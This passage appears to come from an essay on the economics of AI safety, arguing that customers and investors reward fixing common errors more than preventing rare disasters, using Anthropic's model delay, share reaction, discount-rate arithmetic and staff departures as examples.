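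Customers respond more readily to failures in their own work than to rare harms to others. Suppose a business gives an AI system 10,000 tasks a day. If the system ruins one task in 1,000, the business sees about ten failures a day and can switch to another supplier. If one task in 100 billion sets off a serious attack on somebody else, the business would expect to cause one attack about every 27,000 years, so it has no reason to switch. But if all customers together run a billion tasks a day, there will be an attack every 100 days on average.

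The market therefore gives developers a strong reason to fix common errors but only a weak one to prevent rare disasters. Some safety work does both, since a model that follows instructions reliably is more useful and less likely to harm other people. Protecting a model from foreign spies helps customers less, and they will hardly notice it until someone steals the model and misuses it.

### What investors reward

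Before the share sale, many people expected investors to make it harder for AI companies to be cautious. Mills reported in September that the companies would have to keep releasing better models to justify their valuations. She cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion over five years, which frontier developers will have to earn back by outpacing competitors.

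Yet when Anthropic announced its delay, its shares rose by about 7 per cent at the opening of trading, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). At the offering valuation, that is a gain of about $100 billion. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors value safety. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have attracted some buyers. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay didn't affect any product already on sale.

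A short delay costs shareholders little if the company keeps its market position. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late, a discount rate of 10 per cent would reduce its value by about 1 per cent, or $16 billion. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 5 million would be worth the same amount to the world. Investors could lose much more if a rival used the six weeks to take Anthropic's customers, but a joint slowdown would remove most of that danger.

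Safety failures may drive away employees more than customers or investors, because employees learn about problems that never reach the public. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before the share sale, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. Amodei says many people joined because of the company's reputation for responsibility. If enough of them left over a broken promise, the company's recklessness would hurt it long before any disaster. So far, the departures have not visibly slowed it down.
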